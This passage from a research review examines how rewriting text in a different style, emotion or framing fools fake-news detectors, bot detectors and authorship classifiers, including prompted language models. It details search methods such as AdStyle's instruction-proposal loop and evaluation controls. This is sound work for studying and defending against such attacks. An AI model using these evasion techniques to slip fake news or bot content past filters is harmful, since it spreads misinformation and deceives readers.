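When articles were rewritten in a neutral tone, the model missed 66 more fakes, and its results on real news barely changed. Emotional rewrites had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged more than 240 additional real articles, but it also caught at least 171 additional fakes, which offset much of the loss.

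The comparison between neutral and positive rewrites also depends on the measure. They were almost equally damaging by number of correct answers (831 and 829), but the neutral version had a lower macro F1 because that measure penalises a detector that gives one answer most of the time. On PolitiFact, the neutral and positive versions differed by only one correct answer (56 and 57).

Singh and colleagues' figures fit the same account if sensational rewrites make the models call nearly everything fake. Always answering "fake" gives 50% accuracy, which would be 0.56 to 0.65 of the models' accuracy on the original test articles for LUN and 0.80 to 0.85 for GossipCop. These ratios are close to the range they report. They suggest that GPT-3.5's sensational and emotional rewrites share an alarmist tone that makes every article look fake. A model that starts out accurate loses a lot of accuracy this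 way, but Llama 3.1 had little to lose on GossipCop because it was only slightly better than chance.

The two results therefore mostly agree about the direction of the errors. These small models are more likely to classify a text as real if its style is sober and as fake if it is emotional. This helps people who spread fake news in a sober style and hurts honest publishers who write in a lively one.

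Neutral rewrites reduced Llama 3.1's correct answers on PolitiFact from 67 to 56, whereas Singh and colleagues found that objective and neutral rewrites barely affected LLaMA-3's calibration on the same dataset. Several differences between the experiments could explain this disagreement. Singh and colleagues used the older articles, which form the training set, while Tahmasebi and colleagues used the newest fifth. The model versions and instructions also differed. A "positive" article isn't necessarily sensational, and all the rewrites in Singh and colleagues' comparison came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational writing may be unusually uniform.

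### Do larger and newer models resist?

Singh and colleagues tested only small models, but *MANTIS* includes two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters and a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The benchmark changes three attributes separately: writing style, emotion and "dissemination framing", meaning whether the article is framed as public information or written to attract attention and shares. It rewrites fake articles to sound sober (mainstream, neutral or framed as public information) and real articles to sound sensational (tabloid, emotional or attention-seeking). Two annotators found that 58 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the factual claims.

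These are the F1 scores on PolitiFact:

| Detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.4 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.5 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.7 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 89.8 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 80.8 |

The prompted models were vulnerable even when they were large and recent. They lost less on GossipCop, where DeepSeek's score fell from 53.5 to 49.7 at worst, but its accuracy there was only 60% to begin with.

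RoBERTa was unaffected by the change of emotion, although it had lost 21.5 points in Tahmasebi and colleagues' first test. Different instructions probably explain this. *MANTIS* instructs the model to use emotion that suits the event and to leave the writing style alone. Tahmasebi and colleagues asked for a positive version of every fake article, even if it was about a disaster, and making bad news sound cheerful is likely to change much more than the emotion.

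DeepSeek's errors were almost all on articles with one of the two labels. We can work this out from its accuracy and F1 because the test set has 45 real and 45 fake articles, and only one split of the correct answers fits each pair of scores. On the originals, DeepSeek got all 45 articles with one label right and 28 of the 45 with the other. After the three rewrites, it got 45, 44 and 44 of the first group right, and 14, 13 and 12 of the second.

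The scores alone do not show which label means real and which means fake. The better-recognised articles are presumably the real ones, because Llama 3.1 got all 45 real articles right and only 22 of the fakes when Tahmasebi and colleagues asked it nearly the same question about the same test set. If so, DeepSeek missed at least half of the fakes it had previously caught once they were rewritten in a sober style, but lost at most one correct answer when real news was rewritten in a tabloid, emotional or attention-seeking style. This is close to Tahmasebi and colleagues' result but unlike Singh and colleagues'. Newer models may be less likely to label lively writing as fake, or GPT-5-mini's rewrites may be milder than GPT-3.5's.

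Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested stronger commercial models, but only on real articles. Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real entertainment stories in the style of hard news and asked four models about both versions. These are the shares that the models wrongly called fake:

| Model | Original | Hard-news style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% | 10% |
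| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 2% |

None of the shares fell, although they should have if sober writing made these models more trusting. GPT-5.2's share rose, but only nine answers changed, seven in one direction and two in the other, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Besides changing the style, the rewrites were 40% shorter on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. A story without its names and details may well look less credible, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the sober style.

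The models' answers were unstable even without a rewrite. In a larger test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had classified 249 real entertainment stories as fake. When Lai reran those stories with the same prompt, 94 of the answers changed. Choosing only stories that the model had got wrong exaggerates the instability, because the model will often get a borderline story wrong once and right the next time. Still, researchers who run each version only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of style.

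The larger test also found that GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of real hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar gap (17.5% and 7.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged at most 1.5% of either kind. The style rewrites did not reduce the errors, so the topic itself may cause them. In about a third of a sample of explanations, the models treated claims about private lives as impossible to verify. The low rates for Claude and Gemini do not prove that they are good detectors, because a model that answers "real" to almost everything would also have a low rate. Lai tested only DeepSeek on fake stories, and it caught 51.3% of them.

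Large losses are therefore not limited to small models. They also occur in commercial models. GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT, two older ones, lost 9 to 27 points of F1 in Wu and colleagues' test. The newer commercial models in Lai's study were tested on only 50 rewrites, all of real news. None of the detectors could search the web, and a detector that checks claims against other sources might depend much less on style.

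### Is the attribute to blame, or the rewriting?

A rewritten article has a new attribute value, such as a different tone, but it also differs from the original because a language model wrote it. To attribute a classifier's errors to the new value, researchers need to know how many errors the model's rewriting causes by itself.

The most direct control is to have the same language model rewrite the text without naming an attribute in the instruction. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested such plain paraphrases, though on other data. They trained 17 detectors on short news items about COVID-19 and had three models paraphrase the test items. All 17 detectors did worse on the paraphrases. Their F1 scores fell by 0.8 to 4.8 points on GPT's paraphrases and by 3.1 to 6.8 points on those from Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. On LIAR, a dataset of politicians'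 statements with six levels of truthfulness, the paraphrases had no consistent effect, but the detectors' scores there were so low (about 20 points) that they had little room to fall.

Rewriting alone probably doesn't explain the large effects, because a few points is much less than the 21.5 points that RoBERTa lost or the roughly 20 that DeepSeek lost. It could explain most of the small ones, such as the 2.6 to 5.9 points that trained detectors lost on GossipCop.

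Even a plain paraphrase isn't a perfect control. Das and Dodge found that sentiment shifted substantially in about 7% of GPT's paraphrases, including some that an automatic measure rated as very similar in meaning to the original. In one case, a warning about a COVID hoax became friendly advice on how to check information, and BERT's classification changed from "fake" to "real".

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, compared plain and attribute-specific rewrites within one experiment. They used rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and arranged the training data so that an attribute went with the label. For example, most fake items might be negative and most real ones positive. In the test data they reversed the pairing. They did this for sentiment, formality and simple or complex vocabulary, and also for generic rewriting with no attribute. These are average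 accuracies over 16 datasets:

| Detector | Original | Generic rewriting | Sentiment | Formality | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 78.1% | 17.3% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 80.2% | 11.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 (prompted) | 58.8% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral (prompted) | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

Generic rewriting lowered the trained detectors' accuracy almost as much as rewriting for a chosen attribute, and it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy more than rewriting for sentiment did. A trained detector can evidently use any trace that a language model leaves in a text if the trace correlates with the label. But Wan and colleagues planted these correlations in the training data, much as in a backdoor attack. The experiment shows how readily detectors learn a shortcut, but the near-zero accuracies do not estimate how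 strongly ordinary detectors depend on one.

The prompted models had no training data from which to learn the planted shortcut, and they lost at most about six points. But they were close to guessing from the start, so the small drop is weak evidence that they ignore style.

A second kind of control uses the same generator to produce versions with opposite attribute values. Tahmasebi and colleagues made neutral and negative versions of the same articles with nearly identical prompts. On GossipCop, Llama 3.1 gave the label "fake" 363 times for the neutral versions, 936 times for the negative versions and 426 times for the originals. If rewriting alone were the cause, the two versions should have had similar effects. Singh and colleagues' comparison of sober and sensational tones controls for rewriting in the same way.

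Tahmasebi and colleagues also took the positive, negative and neutral versions of some articles and rewrote them all in a neutral tone. Llama 3.1's F1 on the results stayed within two points of its score after a single neutral rewrite, so neither the second rewrite nor the sentiment of the first made much difference. This suggests that the final tone caused the drop in F1, but it does not rule out a one-time effect of replacing human writing with a model's.

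Singh and colleagues say the most important experiment left to do is a third control, in which the same models would sort the same rewrites by topic. Nobody has yet run it on their data. Sensational rewrites may be so unlike ordinary news that a model would do worse on any task. If its accuracy on topics also fell, the model would be having trouble with unusual text in general. If it still sorted the topics correctly but misjudged the truth, that would point to a specific link between style and credibility.

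The result could still mislead, because recognising a topic is much easier than judging whether a story is true. A few words such as "senator" and "vote" may be enough to identify the topic, even if the rest of the article is confusing. It would be fairer to compare fake news detection with a task on which the models are about as accurate. Changes in style can also fool topic classifiers. StyleAdv fooled encoders on most news articles, although it had many tries at each.

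The *MANTIS* scores give another reason for caution about naming a particular attribute as the cause of the errors. DeepSeek correctly classified 73 of the original PolitiFact articles, but it misclassified at least one of the three rewrites for 18 of them. The change of framing alone must have caused errors on at least 17, because the number of correct answers fell from 73 to 56. So the three attributes led to errors on almost exactly the same articles. Either the three sober versions of a fake article are much alike despite the different prompts, or these were borderline cases where any rewrite would have caused an error. Testing a set of plain paraphrases would help to decide between these explanations.

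The overlap was smaller for a weaker model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On GossipCop, it misclassified 41 articles only after the change of style, 42 only after the change of emotion and 82 only after the change of framing. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the model's accuracy on GossipCop was close to that of random guessing and small changes of any kind could alter its answers.

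### When style is the evidence

In some tasks, style is relevant to the label. A bot detector, for example, decides whether a person or a program runs a social-media account based partly on how the account writes. Rewriting a bot's posts in another style weakens that evidence without changing the true label.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested two classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One used features of the text, such as the number of links, hashtags and exclamation marks in the profile and a sample post. The other used the account's age, follower count and similar data. After a language model rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the other classifier's results were essentially unchanged.

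The second half of this result follows from the design, because rewriting a post can't change the age of an account. The more informative finding is that the account classifier did better than the text classifier even before the attack. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the account classifier had an AUC of 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830.

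Katyal also used fixed rules rather than a language model for the rewriting. The rules removed surplus links, hashtags and mentions and reduced capitals and punctuation, but did not change the wording. A language model could change much more. In a harsher test, Katyal changed the feature values directly instead of editing the text, moving them towards those of human accounts. This lowered the text classifier's AUC to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

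Identifying which language model wrote a text depends on style even more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained classifiers to tell apart summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. All four models had summarised the same documents, so the content was of little help. The classifiers correctly identified the source of 85.9% of the original summaries. When each summary was rewritten to look like the work of a particular other model, the classifiers named that model in 60.8% of cases, and in 70.2% for news articles. The rewrites transferred to these classifiers even though the attack was developed without running them.

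A simple prompt was not enough to make one model's summaries pass as another's. Yuan and colleagues trained a rewriting model for this purpose. They also tried six existing methods, three of them based on prompts. With the best of these, only 33.1% of summaries were attributed to the intended model, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four models. Language models are trained on many descriptions and examples of tabloid writing, but they probably represent the differences between Grok's and Claude's summaries much less precisely.

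The true label is also less clear in this task. When a third model rewrites a summary by Claude to look like GPT's, some of the words are the third model's own, so the label "Claude" is no longer entirely right, although "GPT" is still wrong.

Fake-news detection lies between these tasks and sentiment classification. A sober style doesn't make a claim true, so style is strictly irrelevant to the label. But a detector that can't look up facts has to judge unfamiliar claims by how plausible they are and how the article presents them. If it ignored style completely, it would resist these attacks better, but it would also lose information that helps it classify ordinary news.

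## How are attribute values searched, and can new attributes be found automatically?

A language model can rewrite a text to fit almost any phrase, so an attacker has too many possible attribute values to try them all and has to choose among them. CAT-Gen tries every value on a short list, and StyleAdv samples repeated rewrites in a few fixed styles. A newer system, AdStyle, uses a language model to generate new values based on how well earlier ones worked.

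| Search | What it needs from the classifier | Classifier runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value (CAT-Gen) | Confidence scores | 9 per review | The worst listed category for each review |
| Repeated samples (StyleAdv) | Final labels | Up to 50 per text | A rewrite in one of five styles that fools the classifier |
| Proposed values (AdStyle) | Confidence scores on labelled texts | About 9,000 in total | New style instructions that confuse the classifier on many texts |

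CAT-Gen needs the confidence scores only to rank the categories, so an attacker who sees only the final labels can still find out whether any category works. AdStyle takes 9,000 runs, as many as CAT-Gen needs for 1,000 reviews. However, an attacker can apply the instructions AdStyle produces to any new text without searching again.

### How AdStyle proposes new styles

*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdStyle to train a fake-news detector on styles that confuse it. Each of its ten rounds has five steps:

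1. A language model receives a list of earlier style instructions with their scores, ordered from worst to best. The prompt asks for a new instruction that differs from all of them and gets a lower (better) score. The model writes 30 candidates. In the first round, the list contains instructions from Wu and colleagues.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrites 30 randomly chosen training articles according to each candidate.
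3. The detector rates the rewrites, and AdStyle computes a score for each candidate.
4. AdStyle selects three candidates that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole training set with these three instructions, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites.

The score of an instruction is:

score = |0.5 − AUC|

Here AUC measures how reliably the detector ranks fake articles above real ones. If the AUC on the rewritten articles is 0.85, the detector still separates fake from real fairly well and the score is 0.35. If the AUC is 0.55, the detector is almost guessing and the score is 0.05.

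Thirty articles are few for comparing instructions. With 15 real and 15 fake articles, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so an instruction that gets 0.55 may be no more confusing than one that gets 0.65. Taking the best of 30 candidates also favours those that got a lucky sample.

The instructions soon become strange. One from the first round specifies "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror", and one from the next specifies a malevolent and apocalyptic tone with surrealism and existential dread. A person listing styles would probably not think of these, but few publishers of fake news would use them either. They may confuse the detector simply because it has rarely seen such text. Park and colleagues report that AdStyle's rewrites had an average perplexity of 9.05 under the detector's underlying language model, compared with 4.26 for rewrites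 in the four conventional tones that Wu and colleagues used.

To test the proposal step, Park and colleagues removed the list of earlier instructions and scores from the prompt. The detector trained on the resulting rewrites had an AUC of 0.82 on articles in CNN's style, compared with 0.92 for the full method. Replacing the exact scores with "high", "medium" and "low" lowered the AUC only to 0.91. The list clearly helps, but the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from the scores. The earlier instructions may help even without scores, because the model can avoid repeating them.

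These figures measure detectors after training. Park and colleagues do not report the search's attack success rate against a fixed detector, so we can't directly compare its strength with CAT-Gen's or StyleAdv's.

### How AdStyle selects three instructions

To compare the effects of candidate instructions, AdStyle uses BERT to turn each original and rewritten article into a vector. For each instruction, it subtracts the average vector of the originals from the average vector of the rewrites. The difference shows how far, and in which direction, the instruction moves articles on average.

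AdStyle multiplies this difference by two weights. The weight for confusion is:

confusion weight = 1 − 1.8 × |AUC − 0.5|

An AUC of 0.85 gives a weight of 0.37, and an AUC of 0.55 gives 0.91. The factor 1.8 keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1. The weight for meaning has the same range and depends on the share of rewrites that GPT-3.5 judges to mean the same as their originals. An instruction that leaves the detector's AUC high or often changes the meaning therefore gets a short vector.

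AdStyle then selects three vectors using the starting step of k-means++, a method for grouping data points. This step picks the first point at random, then picks each further point with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest point already chosen, so the chosen points tend to be far apart.

For example, suppose four instructions move articles by the same distance and all have a meaning weight of 0.9. AdStyle has already picked "sarcastic", and the three others remain:

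| Instruction | AUC | Vector length after weighting | Direction compared with "sarcastic" | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 0.55 | 0.82 | – | Already picked |
| Mocking | 0.60 | 0.74 | Same | 0.3% |
| Chaotic | 0.55 | 0.82 | At a right angle | 63% |
| Formal | 0.85 | 0.33 | At a right angle | 37% |

"Mocking" confuses the detector much more than "formal" does, but it has almost no chance of being selected because it duplicates "sarcastic". Avoiding duplicates makes sense for training, where a second sarcastic version of an article would add little. An attacker who wants only the most damaging instruction could skip this step and choose the instruction with the lowest score.

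Even in training, the selection step matters less than the proposals. When Park and colleagues picked three of the 30 candidates at random instead of using the selection step, the trained detector's AUC against the four publishers' styles was only 0.4 to 1.7 points lower. With about 155 test articles, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Why does AdStyle aim for an AUC of 0.5?

AdStyle gives an AUC of 0.15 a score of 0.35, the same as for an AUC of 0.85. At 0.15, the detector would usually rate a real article as more likely to be fake than a fake one, which would seem even better for an attacker than an AUC of 0.5. But Park and colleagues want to avoid instructions that reverse the detector's predictions because, they say, these disrupt the articles' content and style.

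The reasoning is probably as follows. A detector with an AUC of 0.15 still separates real from fake articles well, but with the labels swapped. AdStyle gives real and fake articles the same instruction, and a change of tone that applies to both is unlikely to swap the labels. A likelier cause is that the rewriting changed the claims, in which case training on the old labels would teach the detector errors. An AUC near 0.5 can be explained without a change in the claims, because the new style may simply hide the cues the detector relied on.

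Wu and colleagues pushed detectors below chance by rewriting fake articles in a sober style and real articles in a lurid one, without intending to change any claims. AdStyle does not test opposite style instructions for fake and real articles.

AUC also misses a common kind of failure. Suppose a detector rates two real articles 0.1 and 0.3 for being fake and two fake articles 0.7 and 0.9. A lurid rewrite raises these ratings to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. The detector now classifies all four articles as fake, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But it still rates both fake articles above both real ones, so the AUC remains 1 and the instruction gets the worst possible score, 0.5. In experiments by Tahmasebi and colleagues, emotional rewrites pushed Llama 3.1 towards "fake" in much the same way. Testers who care about these errors should score instructions by accuracy on real and fake articles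 separately.

### What happens when attributes are combined?

AdStyle can generate new tones, but the format of its instructions hardly changes. Park and colleagues note that starting from similar instructions produces similar new ones. A wider search could change several attributes at once. Wang and colleagues say CAT-Gen could handle more than one attribute, though they tested only product category.

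The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. Ten topics, five styles and three tones give 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 settings, including the original. Trying the other 149 on 1,000 texts takes 149,000 rewrites and as many classifier runs. A fourth attribute with four values raises the number of settings to 600.

Changing one attribute at a time takes only 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 rewrites per text, but it misses failures that occur only when attributes are combined. For example, a classifier may handle phone reviews and sarcastic reviews correctly but fail on sarcastic phone reviews. A greedy search also takes 15 rewrites. It finds the topic that hurts the classifier most, keeps it while trying the styles, and then keeps the topic and the worst style while trying the tones. It can find some combinations, but if the classifier handles phone reviews correctly, the search will probably choose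 another topic and never try a sarcastic phone review.

Researchers who test image models have the same problem. *FailureAtlas* (2025) looks for things that image generators draw badly, using a list of 437 attributes. These form 95,266 pairs, even before choosing an object. It arranges the combinations of objects and attributes as a tree and searches it layer by layer. For each combination, it generates, for example, 25 images and records a failure if too few of them match the request. *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for groups of images that a model gets wrong, uses a faster way to enumerate combinations because there are so many. Testers could adapt both ideas to text, but they would also have to check that each rewrite keeps its true label.

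### The worst value for one text or on average?

CAT-Gen and StyleAdv look for whatever fools the classifier on one particular text. AdStyle looks for an instruction that confuses the detector on a whole sample. In symbols, with L for the classifier's loss and xᵢ(a) for text i rewritten with attribute value a, the two targets are:

worst value for text i = argmax over a of L(xᵢ(a), yᵢ)

worst value on average = argmax over a of the mean of L(xᵢ(a), yᵢ) over all texts i

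An evader with one message to get through a filter needs only one attribute value that works for that message, but a tester learns more from seeing which values cause errors across many inputs. Suppose two sentiment classifiers are each tested on 100 reviews, and every review is rewritten for nine other product categories. The first classifier fails on two reviews in each category, a different two each time. The second fails on 18 phone rewrites and no others. If an attack succeeds when any rewrite of a review fools the classifier, the success rate is 18% for both. But the first classifier seems to make scattered errors, while the second has a specific problem with phones that its developers can investigate.

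Wang and colleagues ran the classifier on every category for every review, so they had the data to make this distinction. But they report only the accuracy after the search picked the worst category for each review.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives a formal version of the second target for image classifiers. It calls an attribute an error attribute if, among images with the same true label, the model's error rate is much higher for those with the attribute than for those without it. In existing data, the two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, phone reviews may be shorter than knife reviews. Rewrites allow a better comparison, because the same review can appear once as a knife review and once as a phone review. The tester should then confirm the result on new texts, since the category that ranks worst of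 nine in one sample may do so by chance.

### Does the generator deliver the requested value?

All of these searches assume that a rewrite has the attribute value the attacker requested. If it doesn't, the search may link the classifier's errors to the wrong value. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30% of reviews about phones and 10% of others. If only 60% of the "phone" rewrites are about phones, the measured error rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, which understates the true rate of 30% for phone reviews. If the requested category has no effect on the generator's output, trying nine categories is the same as drawing nine ordinary paraphrases.

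*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) measured how reliably generators follow requests for several attributes at once. The generators wrote restaurant reviews with a requested sentiment, cuisine, verb tense and gender (a label for writing style in this dataset). There were 40 combinations, and training left out one of them, which served as the test. Separate classifiers checked the output. The table gives the share of texts with the requested value, for eight earlier systems and for the best method that Bing and Shao tried on two models:

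| Attribute | Chance | Earlier systems | GPT-2 Medium | LLaMA-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50% | 50–94% | 80.9% | 98.1% |
| Tense | 50% | 48–69% | 66.9% | 75.0% |
| Cuisine | 20% | 20–78% | 53.2% | 64.9% |
| Gender | 50% | 49–60% | 41.3% | 67.6% |

Most systems controlled gender at close to chance accuracy, and GPT-2 Medium did worse than chance. The left-out combination always included "male", so a generator would score below 50% if the checking classifier labeled most of its reviews "female". We would learn almost nothing about a classifier's gender bias by attacking it with such a generator.

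If errors on the four attributes were independent, only about 32% of LLaMA's texts would have all four requested values (0.981 × 0.750 × 0.649 × 0.676). When LLaMA was trained on half of the 40 combinations of values, its average accuracy per attribute was 86.9% on those combinations and 69.5% on the 20 left out of training. This drop matters for a search over 150 settings, because some of them will be rare or absent in any collection of reviews.

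Product category, the attribute changed in CAT-Gen, is easier to control than gender, but control is still unreliable. On Amazon reviews with six product topics, a small GPT-2 model produced the requested topic in 74.3% of texts when it had seen the combination of topic and sentiment in training. For positive clothing reviews, a combination it had not seen, the rate was 61.2%.

The generator's own classifiers can't be relied on to catch these failures. One method that Bing and Shao tested adjusts the generator's internal code until built-in classifiers detect all the requested values in it. They did detect them, but the generator produced repetitive or unrelated text, and its average accuracy was 41% to 47%, when guessing would give 42.5%. Even the separate classifiers sometimes scored bad text too highly. They gave LLaMA's gibberish an average of 64% on the left-out combination, because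 their default answers for such text matched three of the four requested values.

Bing and Shao used models with at most 3 billion parameters for the tests with several attributes, and large language models probably follow requests for a topic or tone much better. But how well control works still depends on the attribute. Yuan and colleagues tried several existing methods, including some based on prompts, and even the best could rarely make one model's summaries pass as another's. An attacker can check a sample by hand, or use an independent classifier and a fluency test, and drop the rewrites that lack the requested value.

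### Can a program find the attributes itself?

Wang and colleagues ended their paper by asking for a way to automatically identify attributes and the regions where a classifier is weak. AdStyle does a small part of this by finding new values, but a person still chose style as the attribute.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read unlabelled training texts and propose patterns that might mislead a classifier, such as a negative word in one sentence of a pair. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* then uses a statistical test to keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, a second language model checks the edits, and *UNMASK* measures how much the classifier's answer shifts.

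The last step matters because a classifier may not use a correlation in its training data. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the entailment task, *UNMASK* found ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, such as religions or ethnicities, although nobody had told the program to look for them.

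*UNMASK* found no pattern that BERT misused for sentiment. It tested five patterns on short film reviews and eight on longer ones, and removing them hardly changed BERT's answers. Sentiment classifiers may still be vulnerable to attacks that change topic or style, as CAT-Gen and StyleAdv do. Ravuru and Srivastava state that *UNMASK* can't detect topic or style bias, because no short program can decide whether a text has a given topic or style.

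Descriptions in ordinary language avoid this limit. In *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), two language models take turns to produce and refine a description of the texts that a classifier tends to get wrong. Such a description could name a topic or a tone. But it summarises errors on existing texts. Showing that the topic causes the errors would require rewriting texts to change their topic.

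*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to combining open-ended proposals with such a test, but it studies reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A language model sees two responses and proposes, without a preset list, properties that might explain why one scored higher. Feedback from the reward model then trains it to propose properties that affect the score. If this approach were applied to a text classifier and paired with a generator that can reliably change a topic or style, it would provide much of what Wang and colleagues asked for.

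An automatic search would still need a way to decide whether a property that changes a classifier's answer is a misleading cue or evidence the classifier is supposed to use. In CAT-Gen, people made this judgement when they chose product category. *UNMASK* at first leaves it to a language model, which is asked for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. On film reviews, the patterns that passed the statistical test included words that express sentiment, which are directly relevant to the label. *UNMASK* rejected them only because its edits removed the words but kept the sentiment, and BERT's answers stayed the same. An automatic search for attributes therefore depends even more than CAT-Gen does on rewrites that keep the true label.

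## Does the true label really stay the same?

The true label often changes. People confirmed the original sentiment in only 3% to 77% of the rewrites that had fooled sentiment classifiers, depending on the attack and the classifier. The label can change because it depends on the attribute, or because the generator also changed something else.

### Two ways to lose the label

Some words praise one product and criticise another. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney gives the example of "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. Suppose an attacker asks a generator to turn a film review that praises an "unpredictable plot" into a car review. If the generator changes only the product, it will write "unpredictable steering", which follows the instruction but turns the praise into a complaint.

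Turney's early review classifier had the same problem. It scored two-word phrases by how strongly they were associated with "excellent" and with "poor", and it labelled 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised a character for seeming "even more evil", but the classifier counted "more evil" as a complaint, which it would be in a review of a bank.

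One of CAT-Gen's own examples shows the other kind of failure. A positive review calls a knife amazing and says the owner "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". In the phone version, this becomes "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle", and the classifier labels the review negative. Turning a knife into a phone case requires some new nouns, but not the change from "switched" to "problem".

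The rewrite still begins with "amazing case", so many readers would probably call it positive. But the error may have little to do with phones. The classifier may have reacted to "problem", which is a reasonable sign of a complaint about any product. A tester could put "switched" back into the rewrite and run the classifier again. If the answer returned to "positive", the change of product alone would not explain the error.

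A better generator would avoid the mistake in the knife review, but precision alone would not help with "unpredictable". To keep the praise, the generator must also replace the adjective, for example with "responsive". The instructions "change only the product" and "keep the sentiment" can therefore conflict, and a prompt should specify which takes priority.

### What does "irrelevant" mean?

An irrelevant attribute can still correlate with the label, as when 90% of the book reviews in a dataset are positive but only 60% of the phone reviews are. Knowing the category then helps someone guess the sentiment of a review they have not read. But once they have read that a phone "lasts all day and never drops a call", the category no longer helps them judge the reviewer's opinion.

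Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what a classifier should do with such an attribute. Let x(a) be the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value a and everything else were the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if, for all values a and a′ and for every text (apart from a set with probability zero):

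f(x(a)) = f(x(a′))

This is a condition on the classifier's answer. The attribute is irrelevant if a careful reader's answer meets the same condition, so that x(a) and x(a′) have the same true label. An attack finds a real fault only when the reader's answer stays the same and the classifier's changes. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Classifier's answer stays the same | Classifier's answer changes |
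|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | No error | Genuine failure |
| True label changes | Error that the attack overlooks | Correct answer that the attack counts as a failure |

An attack that keeps the original label misjudges the classifier in both cells of the bottom row. For example, if the classifier still labels the "unpredictable steering" review positive, the attack wrongly counts that answer as correct.

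"Everything else" includes the reviewer's opinion. The car version of a happy filmgoer's review is what a happy driver would have written, and that driver would not have praised unpredictable steering. An invariant classifier can therefore use the product, and may need to, because "unpredictable" can be praise for a film but a complaint about a car's steering.

An attribute can also affect the label indirectly. Veitch and colleagues consider a program that predicts whether shoppers will find a review helpful. Sentiment could affect this because a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. The researchers say that whether a classifier should use such a link is a judgement for each application.

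### Testing for invariance without rewrites

Nobody can observe what the same reviewer would have written about a different product, so a rewrite is only a guess. But Veitch and colleagues proved that every invariant classifier must meet a condition that can be tested on ordinary data. The condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

With star ratings, the label causes the text, because reviewers form an opinion and then write a review to explain it. The classifier's output must then be independent of the attribute among texts with the same true label. In the example above, a perfect classifier labels 90% of book reviews and 60% of phone reviews positive, so its output depends on category overall. But among the truly positive reviews, it labels every book and phone review positive. A classifier that recognised 95% of the positive book reviews and only 85% of the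 positive phone reviews would violate this requirement.

With helpfulness votes, the text causes the label, because people read the review before they vote. If the attribute and the label are linked only by a common cause, the classifier's output must be independent of the attribute overall. For example, book buyers may write more positive reviews than other customers and also click "helpful" more readily. Suppose a classifier predicts helpfulness only from whether a review is detailed, and half of the reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment. These are invented shares of reviews that readers vote helpful:

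| | Detailed | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90% | 50% |
| Negative reviews | 50% | 10% |

The classifier predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it passes the test. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed. The classifier would therefore fail the test for star ratings, even though it ignores sentiment.

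In a third case, the text causes the label but the link comes from how someone selected the data. The star-rating test applies again here, as long as the parts of the text that the attribute affects add no information about the label.

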